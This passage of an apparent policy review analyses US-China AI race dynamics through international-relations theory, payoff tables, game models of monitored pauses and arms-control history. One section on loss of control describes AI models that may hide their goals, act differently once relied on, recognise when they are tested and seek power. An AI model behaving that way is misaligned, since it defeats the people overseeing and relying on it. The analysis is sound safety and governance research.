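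In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane name three conditions that affect whether states cooperate: how far their interests overlap, how much they care about future dealings (the "shadow of the future"), and how many parties there are. They add that how well tit-for-tat works depends on the institutions within which states negotiate. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing would have only two parties, at least at first, which favors cooperation. The shadow of the future may help less. The threat of retaliation deters a state that expects to need the other side later, but a state that expects superintelligence to give it permanent dominance has less reason to fear it. Even if that expectation is wrong, it weakens the mechanism on which Axelrod and Keohane rely.

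The scholars discussed so far take states' interests as given and ask how anarchy affects those states. In "Anarchy Is What States Make of It" (1992), Alexander Wendt argued instead that states learn their interests, and even whom to count as an enemy, from how they have treated each other. British missiles alarm Washington far less than Soviet missiles did, even though no government stood above either country. Wendt would therefore look at how people came to speak of an AI race. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that American-linked actors almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. But changing how rivals see each other usually takes many years of reassuring conduct. Wendt's theory gives governments a reason to start that work, but it offers little protection to one that has to decide about next year's training runs.

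### Attack, defence and telling them apart

Anarchy has lasted for centuries while the danger of war has risen and fallen, so something else must explain the changes in that danger. In a later article, Waltz wrote that nuclear weapons decisively changed how some states provide for their security but left the anarchic structure unchanged. Jervis's theory explains how a technology can have this effect through two variables: whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether observers can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

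Attack has the advantage when destroying an enemy's army and taking its land is easier than protecting one's own. Jervis argues that if a state must spend more than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces, both will tend to enter an arms race. If the side that strikes first does better with the forces it already has, a crisis will tend to become a war. Leaders' beliefs about which side has the advantage matter as much as the truth. Before 1914 European governments had Bismarck's quick victories in mind, so they armed heavily and hurried to mobilise. Trenches and machine guns then gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis writes that if governments had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

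The second variable matters because a state with purely defensive arms, such as forts, threatens no one. Jervis's main nuclear example is the submarine-launched missile of the 1970s, which was probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets and could not attack other submarines. Each superpower could therefore build as many as it liked without endangering the other's ability to retaliate. When defensive weapons can be distinguished from offensive ones, peaceful states can recognise one another, and a state that starts buying offensive weapons gives its neighbours warning.

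States are least safe when attack has the advantage and offensive weapons cannot be told apart from defensive ones, because even peaceful states then have to arm and act like aggressors. If defence has the advantage but the weapons still look alike, the security dilemma is milder, and Jervis thinks this describes most of history. If attack has the advantage but the weapons can be told apart, states can arm for defence without alarming one another, though an aggressor may still win. States are safest when defence has the advantage and everyone can see who is preparing to attack.

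Offensive and defensive purposes are hard to tell apart in frontier AI. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them or exploit them, and the training run looks much the same in both cases. Jervis notes that a new railway alarms neighbours most when it has no commercial value, but almost any large training run has a commercial explanation. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. States could make their purposes clearer after training, for example by showing that they keep a model away from their weapons. They could also invest in uses of AI that favour defenders. Rendall and colleagues think this may be more feasible than capping capability, though they say it needs more research.

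The dispute about AI is mostly about whether it will favour attack or defence. Those who expect it to favour attack fear new biological weapons, or systems that could find an enemy's missile submarines and destroy its deterrent. Fearon's countermeasures are one answer, and Rendall and colleagues also mention that advanced AI could help nuclear forces survive an attack. The sceptics they cite point out that even brilliant inventions must be procured and produced before an army can use them, so a lead of several months in the laboratory might be worth very little in the field.

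So frontier AI probably belongs either to Jervis's worst case or to the milder one, in which defence has the advantage but offensive and defensive weapons still look alike. Which case applies matters greatly for oversight. In the milder case, Jervis writes, a state cannot infer a rival's intentions from the kind of weapons it buys, but the amount it spends is important evidence. Monitoring training compute would provide similar evidence, though in the worst case it might arrive too late to use.

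### A worked example

A simple game shows how much these judgements matter. Two states each choose whether to restrain their AI training or race. The illustrative numbers below show how each state values the possible outcomes.

| One state's choice | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Suppose a state thinks the other will show restraint with probability *p*. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so restraint is the better choice when *p* is above 2/3. In this stag hunt, both states like mutual restraint best, but a government that puts the chance of the other's restraint at 60% should still race.

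If a lone winner would gain a lasting advantage, the payoff for racing alone might rise from 3 to 5. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which exceeds the 4*p* from restraint for every *p*. Restraint is never the best choice in a single play, even for a state that is certain the other will hold back. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, which reassurance alone cannot solve.

A concern for relative gains can have the same effect without a larger prize. Grieco modeled this concern as U = V − *k*(W − V), where V is a state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and *k* measures how much the state minds a gap between them. With the original payoffs, racing alone is then worth 3 + 3*k* and restraining alone −3*k*, while the payoffs when both states make the same choice don't change. The confidence needed for restraint rises from 2/3 to 2/3 + *k*, so once *k* passes 1/3, no amount of confidence is enough.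 This illustrates the realist argument that two states may reject a pause that would benefit both because each worries about how far ahead a cheater would get.

Monitoring changes the payoffs again. Suppose the prize is 5, as before, and the victim has a probability *d* of detecting a secret breakout in time to resume racing, which leaves each side with 2. Cheating on a state that is restraining itself is then worth 5(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, or 5 − 3*d*, which is less than the 4 from mutual restraint when *d* is above 1/3. Inspectors could therefore make cheating worse than restraint even if they missed more than half of all violations.

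Detection also protects the state that keeps its word, because that state sometimes receives 2 instead of 0. With both effects included, restraint is the better choice when *p* is above 2(1 − *d*)/(1 + *d*). If the chance of detection is 50%, a state again needs to be two-thirds confident that the other will restrain itself. If the chance is 80%, 23% confidence is enough, so in this example inspection replaces much of the trust that rivals lack.

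All this depends on how soon the victim discovers the breakout. If discovery comes late and the cheater keeps part of its lead, worth 3 instead of 2, the chance of detection must exceed one half to deter cheating. If the cheater keeps a lead worth 4, even certain detection leaves it no worse off than if it had complied. The time left to respond therefore matters as much as the chance of detection. Models that follow a race over time can represent the delay directly.

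### A race that the winner can lose

In the example so far, winning has been a prize. Rendall and colleagues questioned that assumption in October 2026. Two of the dangers they see in racing, defeat and war, are familiar from older arms races, but losing control of the AI would be new.

Rendall and colleagues describe how a race could lead to war even if nobody wanted one. Faster military automation would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a weaker nuclear power might hand part of its launch decision to machines. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Because nobody can measure AI capabilities well, two governments might both expect to win. One might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its forces. A state that saw its rival pulling ahead might attack before it was too late. Rendall and colleagues are cautious about this last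 danger, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to attack a country with nuclear weapons. They think an attack would become more likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

The danger of losing control comes from how developers train AI. Training rewards a model's behaviour but reveals little about the goals behind it, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour. A model may therefore behave differently once people rely on it, and some frontier models can already tell when they are being tested. More power and resources would help a system achieve its goals, whatever they are. Rendall and colleagues point out that realists say much the same about states. Rendall and colleagues do not claim that disaster is certain, and they quote Rose Hadshar's view that nobody can be extremely confident either that power-seeking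 AI poses a large threat to human survival or that it poses none.

A race makes this danger worse because unsafe systems are quicker to build than safe ones. Racing also takes time and money away from safety research and encourages secrecy, so outsiders find fewer mistakes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of the same authors, had made a similar case. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman go further in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). In their account, states would race for superintelligence because they expect it to bring a decisive military advantage, but a system able to deliver that advantage would probably have to pursue goals on its own. This would make it harder to control, and its power would make a loss of control more destructive. They take no position on how likely such a loss is, but they argue that it is inconsistent to count on such a large advantage and ignore the large risk that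 comes with it.

In the worked example, the risk of losing control lowers the value of winning. Suppose that a lone racer loses control with probability *q*, that mutual restraint carries no such risk, and that losing control is as bad as being left behind, with a value of 0. The prize of 5 is then worth 5(1 − *q*), which is less than the 4 from mutual restraint once *q* exceeds 20%. Above that threshold, neither state has a reason to cheat on a partner it trusts. But if the other side is racing, joining in still brings more than 0, so a state that fears the other will race still has a reason to race.

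This result depends on treating defeat and extinction as equally bad. Suppose instead that a state considers extinction far worse than defeat and values it at −10, and that a rival racing alone has a 10% chance of losing control. Staying out is then worth −1, and joining the race is better only if the chance that somebody loses control stays below 25%. A state that expects its entry to raise the risk above 25% should stay out even though its rival is racing.

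A government that fears falling behind therefore faces two separate questions: how much worse extinction would be than defeat, and how much joining the race would add to the danger. Joining adds more danger if the rival is cutting corners because it feels pursued than if it would be reckless anyway.

Rendall and colleagues do not conclude that limits on training would solve the problem, since they expect the compute needed for training to keep falling. They have more hope for sharing safety research, because no state gains when its rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison holds only in part, because making a model reliably obey its owner may also make it a better weapon, while these devices do not make a warhead more effective.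 States might therefore share some safety methods readily and keep others to themselves.

### Racing for primacy

Others accept that superintelligence could be decisive and dangerous, and conclude that the more careful country should build it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that a country needs a healthy lead to be able to slow down and work on safety at the most dangerous moment. He thought the United States could use such a lead to set up an international safety regime on terms that others would have to accept. He also feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence might never fall.

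The argument is serious because it addresses the hardest case for defenders of mutual restraint, in which a rival refuses any agreement or cannot be trusted to keep one. If that rival is also careless, an American pause might do little more than change where the disaster starts.

Its main weakness is how China might react. Rendall and colleagues observe that the plan assumes Beijing would not attack while it still could and would give in to intimidation afterwards. Jervis explains that a rival is unlikely to feel reassured, because a state that makes itself safe by becoming stronger than everyone else also gains the ability to exploit them. An American lead large enough to make Washington feel secure would therefore alarm Beijing, whatever Washington intended. Rendall and colleagues add that a monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator inside the United States.

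Supporters of an American lead can answer that China is already competing for its own reasons, so American restraint would not calm it, and that a lead gives China a reason to negotiate. This is plausible for a modest lead. But the safety argument works only if the leader uses that lead to slow down. Rendall and colleagues find little sign that the Trump administration, which has declared a policy of global AI dominance, cares whether superintelligence would be safe. The United States could make a promise to slow down more believable by stating in advance when it would do so and letting others check that it had.

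### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base a different policy on the same fears. They expect each great power to sabotage any rival project that came close to securing permanent dominance. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A state could begin by spying on the project, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil a training run, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from racing to build superintelligence. The scheme suits realists because it needs no common authority and hardly any trust.

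Critics, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), doubt that the threat would work. Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a determined programme, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. Nuclear deterrence had a clear trigger because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. But nobody has defined what kind of training run would justify bombing a data centre, and a state that guesses wrongly could start the war it meant to prevent.

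A defender of the scheme can reply that deterrence does not require certainty. A government about to spend a fortune on a training run may hold back if there is a fair chance that someone will ruin it. Small acts of sabotage also do not carry the risks of an air strike. Rendall and colleagues themselves note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba and might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. The reply is strongest for cheap, covert sabotage and weaker for a programme spread across many well-protected sites, where only a large attack would work.

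A state that relies on sabotage has to know what its rival is training, so it needs much of the information that monitoring would provide. An agreement could reduce the danger of a mistaken attack by letting each side show that a suspicious training run was harmless. The threat of sabotage could also provide a penalty for violations, which inspectors cannot impose themselves. But the two policies also conflict. The more a government fears an attack on its data centres, the more it will want to hide them and keep inspectors out, because a report on their location, power supply and defences would be useful to a saboteur. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman attribute many failures of arms control to a similar conflict between openness and security.

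## Game models of an AI race and a monitored pause

A formal model shows what conduct follows from a set of assumptions. Given numbers for how much a state values winning, how much it fears disaster and how many months it has to react, we can calculate whether it does better to race or to pause. The calculation can't show whether Washington or Beijing has those values. Models are useful here because the argument from anarchy depends on payoffs that its supporters rarely state.

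The solution to most of these models is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no player would want to change alone. When a game has more than one equilibrium, the model does not determine which one the players will reach.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Later authors mostly start from this model. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* measures enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to all of them.

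If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, a team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. With *n* teams, these effects balance when each team chooses a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), or full safety if that figure exceeds 1. More rivals and more enmity therefore make the race more dangerous. If μ is 2 and *e* is 1, two teams take every precaution, while five teams choose a safety level of 0.4 and face a 60% chance of disaster.

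In this model, more information surprisingly makes disaster more likely. If the two careful teams each learn their own capability, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 33%, because a team that knows it is weak will gamble. If they also learn each other's capability, the chance rises to 42%, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. Since inspectors produce information about rivals, this looks like an argument against having them.

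Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that the result depends on the earlier model's assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Their model has two states and lets luck affect which one wins. A parameter called decisiveness measures how much a small lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut safety sharply if they find they are close. The first effect is stronger unless decisiveness is high. In their main illustration, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness exceeds 6, a level at which a modest lead nearly guarantees victory.

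The paper illustrates the model with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, but he did not prove it. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles in a hurry. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, showed everyone that the two countries were close, and it started the space race. These cases make the mechanism easier to believe but hardly test it, since the paper gives one example for each combination of a large or small gap with public or private information.

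Neither model includes an agreement. The states learn where they stand and then keep racing, so the results apply more to publishing capabilities during a race than to checking whether both sides are keeping to a limit. They still give inspectors a second reason, besides the fear of theft, to report little beyond compliance. The results also suggest that if an agreement collapsed after both governments had learned they were close in capability, the race that followed could be worse than the one it interrupted.

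A state that knows it is well behind might accept its position. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models risky technology races, finds that a laggard facing a moderately hostile rival does not use a risky technology unless it first catches up. But people may be less patient. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more readily than those who were ahead, and that participants also responded to their opponent's last move. Governments deliberate more than experimental subjects do, but the result is a reason not to assume that a laggard will accept being behind.

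### Races with many rounds

A race that lasts for years gives the players time to learn and retaliate. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) divides development into a series of rounds in which each team either follows safety precautions or ignores them to go faster. A team that ignores them may be found out, and then nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing. Detection deters teams in this model because they would lose their customers, a penalty that a government building AI for its army does not face.

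Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two states that choose between careful and accelerated development of artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Developing it first is worth *A* and coming second is worth *B*. If either state accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. A careful state facing an accelerating one comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. Accelerating against a careful rival therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), before subtracting *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if that gain exceeds *c*. If the gain is smaller than *c*, careful development by both states is an equilibrium, but so is acceleration by both. *The Manhattan Trap* treats the race to superintelligence as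 the second kind of game, which it calls a trust dilemma.

With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, the gain from accelerating is 2, so a shared cost of 1 is too small to stop the race. But this treats AGI as the result of a single decision. Abraham and colleagues then let the states invest over repeated rounds, with a probability *p* that AGI does not arrive in any given round. While they wait, the states earn money from ordinary AI. Careful development by both is now an equilibrium if it earns each state sufficiently more in the meantime than accelerating alone would. The required margin is (1 − *p*)/*p* times the difference between the gain from accelerating and the shared cost, so it is larger when governments expect AGI sooner. With the same numbers, it is 0.11 when *p* is 90% and 1 when *p* is 50%.

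That condition is demanding, because a state that accelerates usually gets better products too. It can be relaxed if each state threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does, and AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round. Cooperation then requires only that both states do better when both are careful than when both race. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because AGI's arrival ends the game and leaves no later round for punishment.

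Repeated play does not always encourage cooperation. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) begins with a single game between the United States and China in which cooperation produces the most growth but both states choose sabotage. Adding decisive new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes competition worse at each step. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds a shared risk that builds up as development continues. In both RAND studies, then, the players' beliefs about shared danger matter more than how often they meet.

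### When self-interest favours a pause

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence often grant that it would be good for everyone collectively but object that it would be bad for each state individually. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines that objection with a game in which two states each choose to race or to pause. The winner's system has a 15% chance of escaping control if the winner raced, and no chance if it paused. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *W* to the loser, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If a system escapes control, each state loses *C*, which can be larger than 1 because the harm of extinction may far exceed the benefit of winning.

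Let *P* be a state's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and let σ measure how uncertain the contest is. Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by *e*^*B*, where *B* = 0.15/σ and *e* is here the base of natural logarithms. If the rival pauses, the state should pause too when

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − *e*^−*B*)(1 − *P*) − 1.

If the rival races, the state should still pause when

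*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15)(*e*^*B* − 1)(1 − *P*) − 1.

Suppose two states are equal, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and there is little uncertainty (σ = 0.1). A state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. When *C* is below 1.6, the only equilibrium is a race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9, a state should still pause if its rival pauses, but race if its rival races. Both outcomes are equilibria, so the states have a problem of trust. Above 8.9, each state should pause even if its rival races, so both pause without needing any assurance about the other.

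The lower threshold depends heavily on how much the loser keeps. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of a safe victory, the threshold falls from 1.6 to 0.8. A government could then prefer to join a pause even if it considered losing control less bad than winning is good.

Unequal states can end up in a fourth situation, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, and *C* is 3. The leader then pauses whatever the follower does, because it is likely to win anyway and has the most to lose from an accident. The follower keeps racing until *C* reaches about 3.6, because the leader's pause gives it a better chance of winning. Opponents of one-sided restraint have this case in mind, and here the mathematics supports them.

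The model refutes the claim that self-interest always requires racing, but it is less clear whether it describes a moratorium. When both states pause, one of them still wins the contest, with the same odds as before, so "pausing" in the formulas is closer to developing superintelligence with perfect care than to leaving it unbuilt. A real moratorium would deny both states the prize for as long as it lasted. In the model, the risk from racing is also 15% whether one state races or both do. Roussel and colleagues chose that figure after looking at surveys in which between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, but the surveys did not cover the added risk of a race.

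They also argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, citing open letters, polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the new safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but *C* may not rise with it. *C* is the ratio of the cost of disaster to the benefit of winning, and a government that comes to believe in superintelligence may raise its estimate of both. More players would make matters worse, as Roussel and colleagues acknowledge. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, though few of those could pay for a frontier training run today.

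### What one country can do alone

The models so far barely cover how long an agreement could last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines this by modeling two countries month by month. The paper was prompted by Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in which the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI matched top human experts, and resume in 2040.

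Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI automates the engineering of machine learning, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the leader covers that distance in 18 months. The follower starts six months behind and advances in two ways. It does research of its own, and it picks up ideas from the leader, a process Gan calls diffusion:

follower's speed = own research + δ × (capability gap).

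In the main example δ is 10.6% a month, so the follower closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month just by learning from the leader. This diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as it gets closer and must rely increasingly on its own research, so it needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. When the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed *a* and the gap is *G*, the catch-up time is ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)/δ.

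This gives a leader more room for restraint than its raw lead suggests. If it pauses alone for 12 months, the longest it can pause without being overtaken, and keeps doing safety research, the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%. A mutual pause of the same length lowers it only slightly further, to 27%. The advantage of an agreement in this model is that the pause can continue after the first year. A 24-month mutual pause lowers the risk to 7%, and a 36-month one lowers it to 2.3%.

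A leader that slows down without stopping can raise or lower the global risk of catastrophe, depending on when it slows. Gan tests a rule that keeps the leader's monthly risk below a ceiling, and another that makes its researchers use an older model. These rules reduce the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65% and 68%, respectively. But when the follower is racing, they raise the global chance from 80% to 97% and 87%. Both rules delay the leader mostly near the end, when systems are most dangerous, which lets a less careful follower catch up then. A rule that spreads the delay evenly, by giving 5% of compute to capability research and 25% to safety throughout, lowers the global risk to 41%.

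The 97% figure, which supporters of a race could quote against any domestic regulation, depends on Gan's assumption that the first country to reach the top of the scale also removes the danger from the other's programme, perhaps by some defensive intervention. If both programmes instead run to completion, the risk is 99% in a full-speed race, 99% under the ceiling and 97% under the older-model rule. Domestic limits then no longer raise the risk, but they barely lower it. The same change weakens the case for pausing much more. A leader's 12-month pause leaves the risk at 94%, and a mutual pause of 24 months leaves it at 79%, because the follower resumes its less careful development afterwards.

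### How a monitored pause can run out of time

Gan next asks whether two governments would agree to a pause and keep to it. In an illustrative example, each country values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4, and the two share control equally unless one breaks out successfully in secret. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Racing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Each country then gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 for a successful secret breakout and 0.6 for waiting while the other breaks out. Without monitoring this is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country gets more by racing whatever the other does.

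Monitoring has to pass two tests. It must first deter cheating. Let *m* be the average number of discoveries a month that inspectors would make if a country were cheating, and *w* the victim's response window in months. The inspectors discover a breakout in time with probability 1 − *e*^−*mw*. The victim then restarts its own programme, and the cheater gets 1.0, the value of an open race, instead of 3.2. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

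*m* ≥ ξ/*w*, where ξ = ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] = 0.383.

At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so *m* must be at least 0.032. At that rate, inspectors would catch only 32% of breakouts in time. That is enough to deter cheating, because a cheater who is caught loses a lot and complying already has a payoff of 2.5.

The second test is whether both countries would pay for the inspectors. Monitoring costs each of them 27*m*, and the agreement is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The lowest *m* that deters cheating equals this limit when the window is 0.383/(1.5/27), or 6.89 months. Monitoring can both deter cheating and cost less than the agreement gains over a race only if the window is longer than that.

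The window shrinks even if both countries comply perfectly. Neither trains a more capable model, so the gap between them stays the same, but both keep installing chips. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months, but the follower's research capacity doubles only once a year because research has diminishing returns. A follower that cheats in the second year starts from the same capability as one that cheats on the first day, but has more chips. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

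An inspection rule that was adequate at first can become useless without anyone noticing. Inspectors who find a violation within ten months would be quick enough at the start, but a year later the follower would already have overtaken the leader by the time they reported it.

| Terms of a 36-month pause | Catch-up time needed (months) | Cooperation supportable through |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 6.89 | Month 18.9 |
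| Victim needs one month to restart | 7.89 | Month 14.8 |
| Victim needs two months to restart | 8.89 | Month 10.9 |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 5.44 | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer. Gan applies a simulated 32% reduction to the 10% risk under cooperation, which raises the value of complying from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country is then less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for inspectors. The date for cheaper monitoring, month 31.8, differs from the others because it marks when the game stops applying. After that month, the pause is due to end before a cheater could catch up. Chips matter as much as inspectors. If compute doubled every three months, cooperation would last only to month 10.9. An agreement that also limited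 the installation of new chips should last longer, though Gan does not model one.

Even within these dates, Gan shows only that cooperation can be an equilibrium, and mutual racing remains one too. If a government expects its rival to cheat from the first day, it does better to cheat as well, however good the inspectors are. As in the simpler two-by-two example, monitoring has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, so cooperation still requires each government to believe that the other will start by complying.

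### Rivals that are nearly equal

In Gan's model, equality between two countries mostly makes agreement harder, because a lead gives the leader time to respond to cheating. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring that follower from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and no agreement could start unless monitoring cost less than it did originally; half the original cost would be low enough. If the two countries are also equal in capability, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once, and monitoring can deter it only if a short lead is not decisive. Cooperation holds until month 12.4 if a cheater needs a 12-month lead to gain a lasting advantage, but it never starts if six months is enough.

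Gan's follower is very weak by this standard. Its own research is equal to what it could do with 1.7% of the leader's compute, and the rest of its progress comes from diffusion. If Chinese laboratories depend less on American ideas than this follower does on the leader's, the window between the United States and China is shorter than in the main example.

A large lead also has a drawback. If the leader expects 60% of the control from an open race instead of half, the same division applies under the agreement, so the follower has less to gain from cooperating and more from a breakout. The last date then falls to month 2.9. Gan does not connect the size of the lead to the division of control, so the model cannot be used to find the best lead. *The IAEA Solution* suggests one way to compensate a follower, who gives up one kind of technology in return for the leader sharing other discoveries.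 Such a pact can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards of being first are high, it works only for some sizes of the gap between leader and follower.

### How much the dates depend on the inputs

Gan calls the calibration illustrative and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The 75% chance of catastrophe in an unrestrained American programme, the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements from the AI Futures Project. The importance of diffusion follows from these judgements, and nobody has measured it. Doubling the length of the takeoff from 18 to 36 months only moves the last date from 18.9 to 19.1.

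The risk of catastrophe matters much more. The game uses chances of 10%, 20% and 40%, which are lower than those in Gan's simulation of the race. When Gan puts the simulated risks into the game, a race becomes so dangerous that a victim of cheating would rather keep waiting than restart. The cheater knows this, so the threat to restart deters nobody, and more monitoring can't help. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, when a race is survivable enough, and cooperation can then be supported until month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, the threat works from the start, but the agreement is worth much less and lasts only until month 0.1.

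So the 18.9 months depend on governments fearing a race enough to want an agreement, but not so much that they would refuse to race if it failed. A very frightening risk would therefore not necessarily make oversight stable, partly because restarting is the only response to a breakout that Gan allows. The sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose could, if it worked, stop a breakout without adding a second racer.

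Other assumptions make an agreement look easier to keep than it might be. The inspectors never raise a false alarm, and in the main example the victim restarts training as soon as they report a violation. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. A delay of a month or two before restarting seems quite possible, and each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months.

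Gan's model also assumes that national payoffs stay fixed during the pause. Patell and Guest (2026) explain why that may be unrealistic in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which studies how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A promise that is credible today may stop being credible once AI has made the country far more powerful. The same growth in power would increase the temptation to break out of the pause, so the inspectors hired at the start might be too few to deter it.

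One of Gan's assumptions may overstate a follower's incentive to cheat. Gan treats a follower as having succeeded when it overtakes the leader's frozen models. But in the main example, a leader that waited out all 36 months and then restarted would still reach the top of the scale first, at month 39.6, because its research is so much faster. If only the finish matters, a follower has little reason to cheat, and it matters less when the follower overtakes the frozen models. That timing is important if a temporary lead can do lasting harm, for example through a cyberattack that disables the leader's programme.

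Gan counts the money and effort that monitoring takes, but its most serious omission is what a country loses by letting a rival see its facilities, a familiar obstacle to arms control. For a rough calculation, suppose each country loses a fixed amount *k* in exposed secrets when it is inspected, whether or not it complies. The gain available to offset monitoring falls from 1.5 to 1.5 − *k*, and the window that the agreement needs rises to 10.34/(1.5 − *k*) months. If *k* is 0.3, a fifth of the gain from cooperating, the last date moves from month 18.9 to about month 12. If *k* exceeds 0.64, the agreement cannot start. Inspectors who could check the limit while seeing less of the data centre would therefore make an agreement last longer, even if they were no better at catching violations.

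## The record of arms control between rivals

In the game models, what a country gives away by admitting inspectors is one loss among several, but in real negotiations it has often been the main obstacle. History also tests the argument from anarchy more directly than any model can, because the argument implies that rivals with no common authority have never accepted inspection.

### The Baruch Plan and the test-ban talks

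In June 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed international ownership of atomic energy. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, explains that a new organisation would have controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would have given up its own bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused. Hatz reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and attributes the failure to the growing hostility of the Cold War, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy, and domestic political manoeuvring. According to one of those works, Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

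This failure is weak evidence about inspection itself, because the plan required much more than inspection and required the weaker side to go first. It is better evidence of what might happen if Washington proposed a freeze on AI training while American companies were ahead.

The next serious attempt followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. According to AFSA's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*, the crisis shook the leaders on both sides and first pushed them towards real nuclear arms control. By early 1963 they were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. According to War on the Rocks, both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government should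 accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The two sides also disagreed about how inspectors would work.

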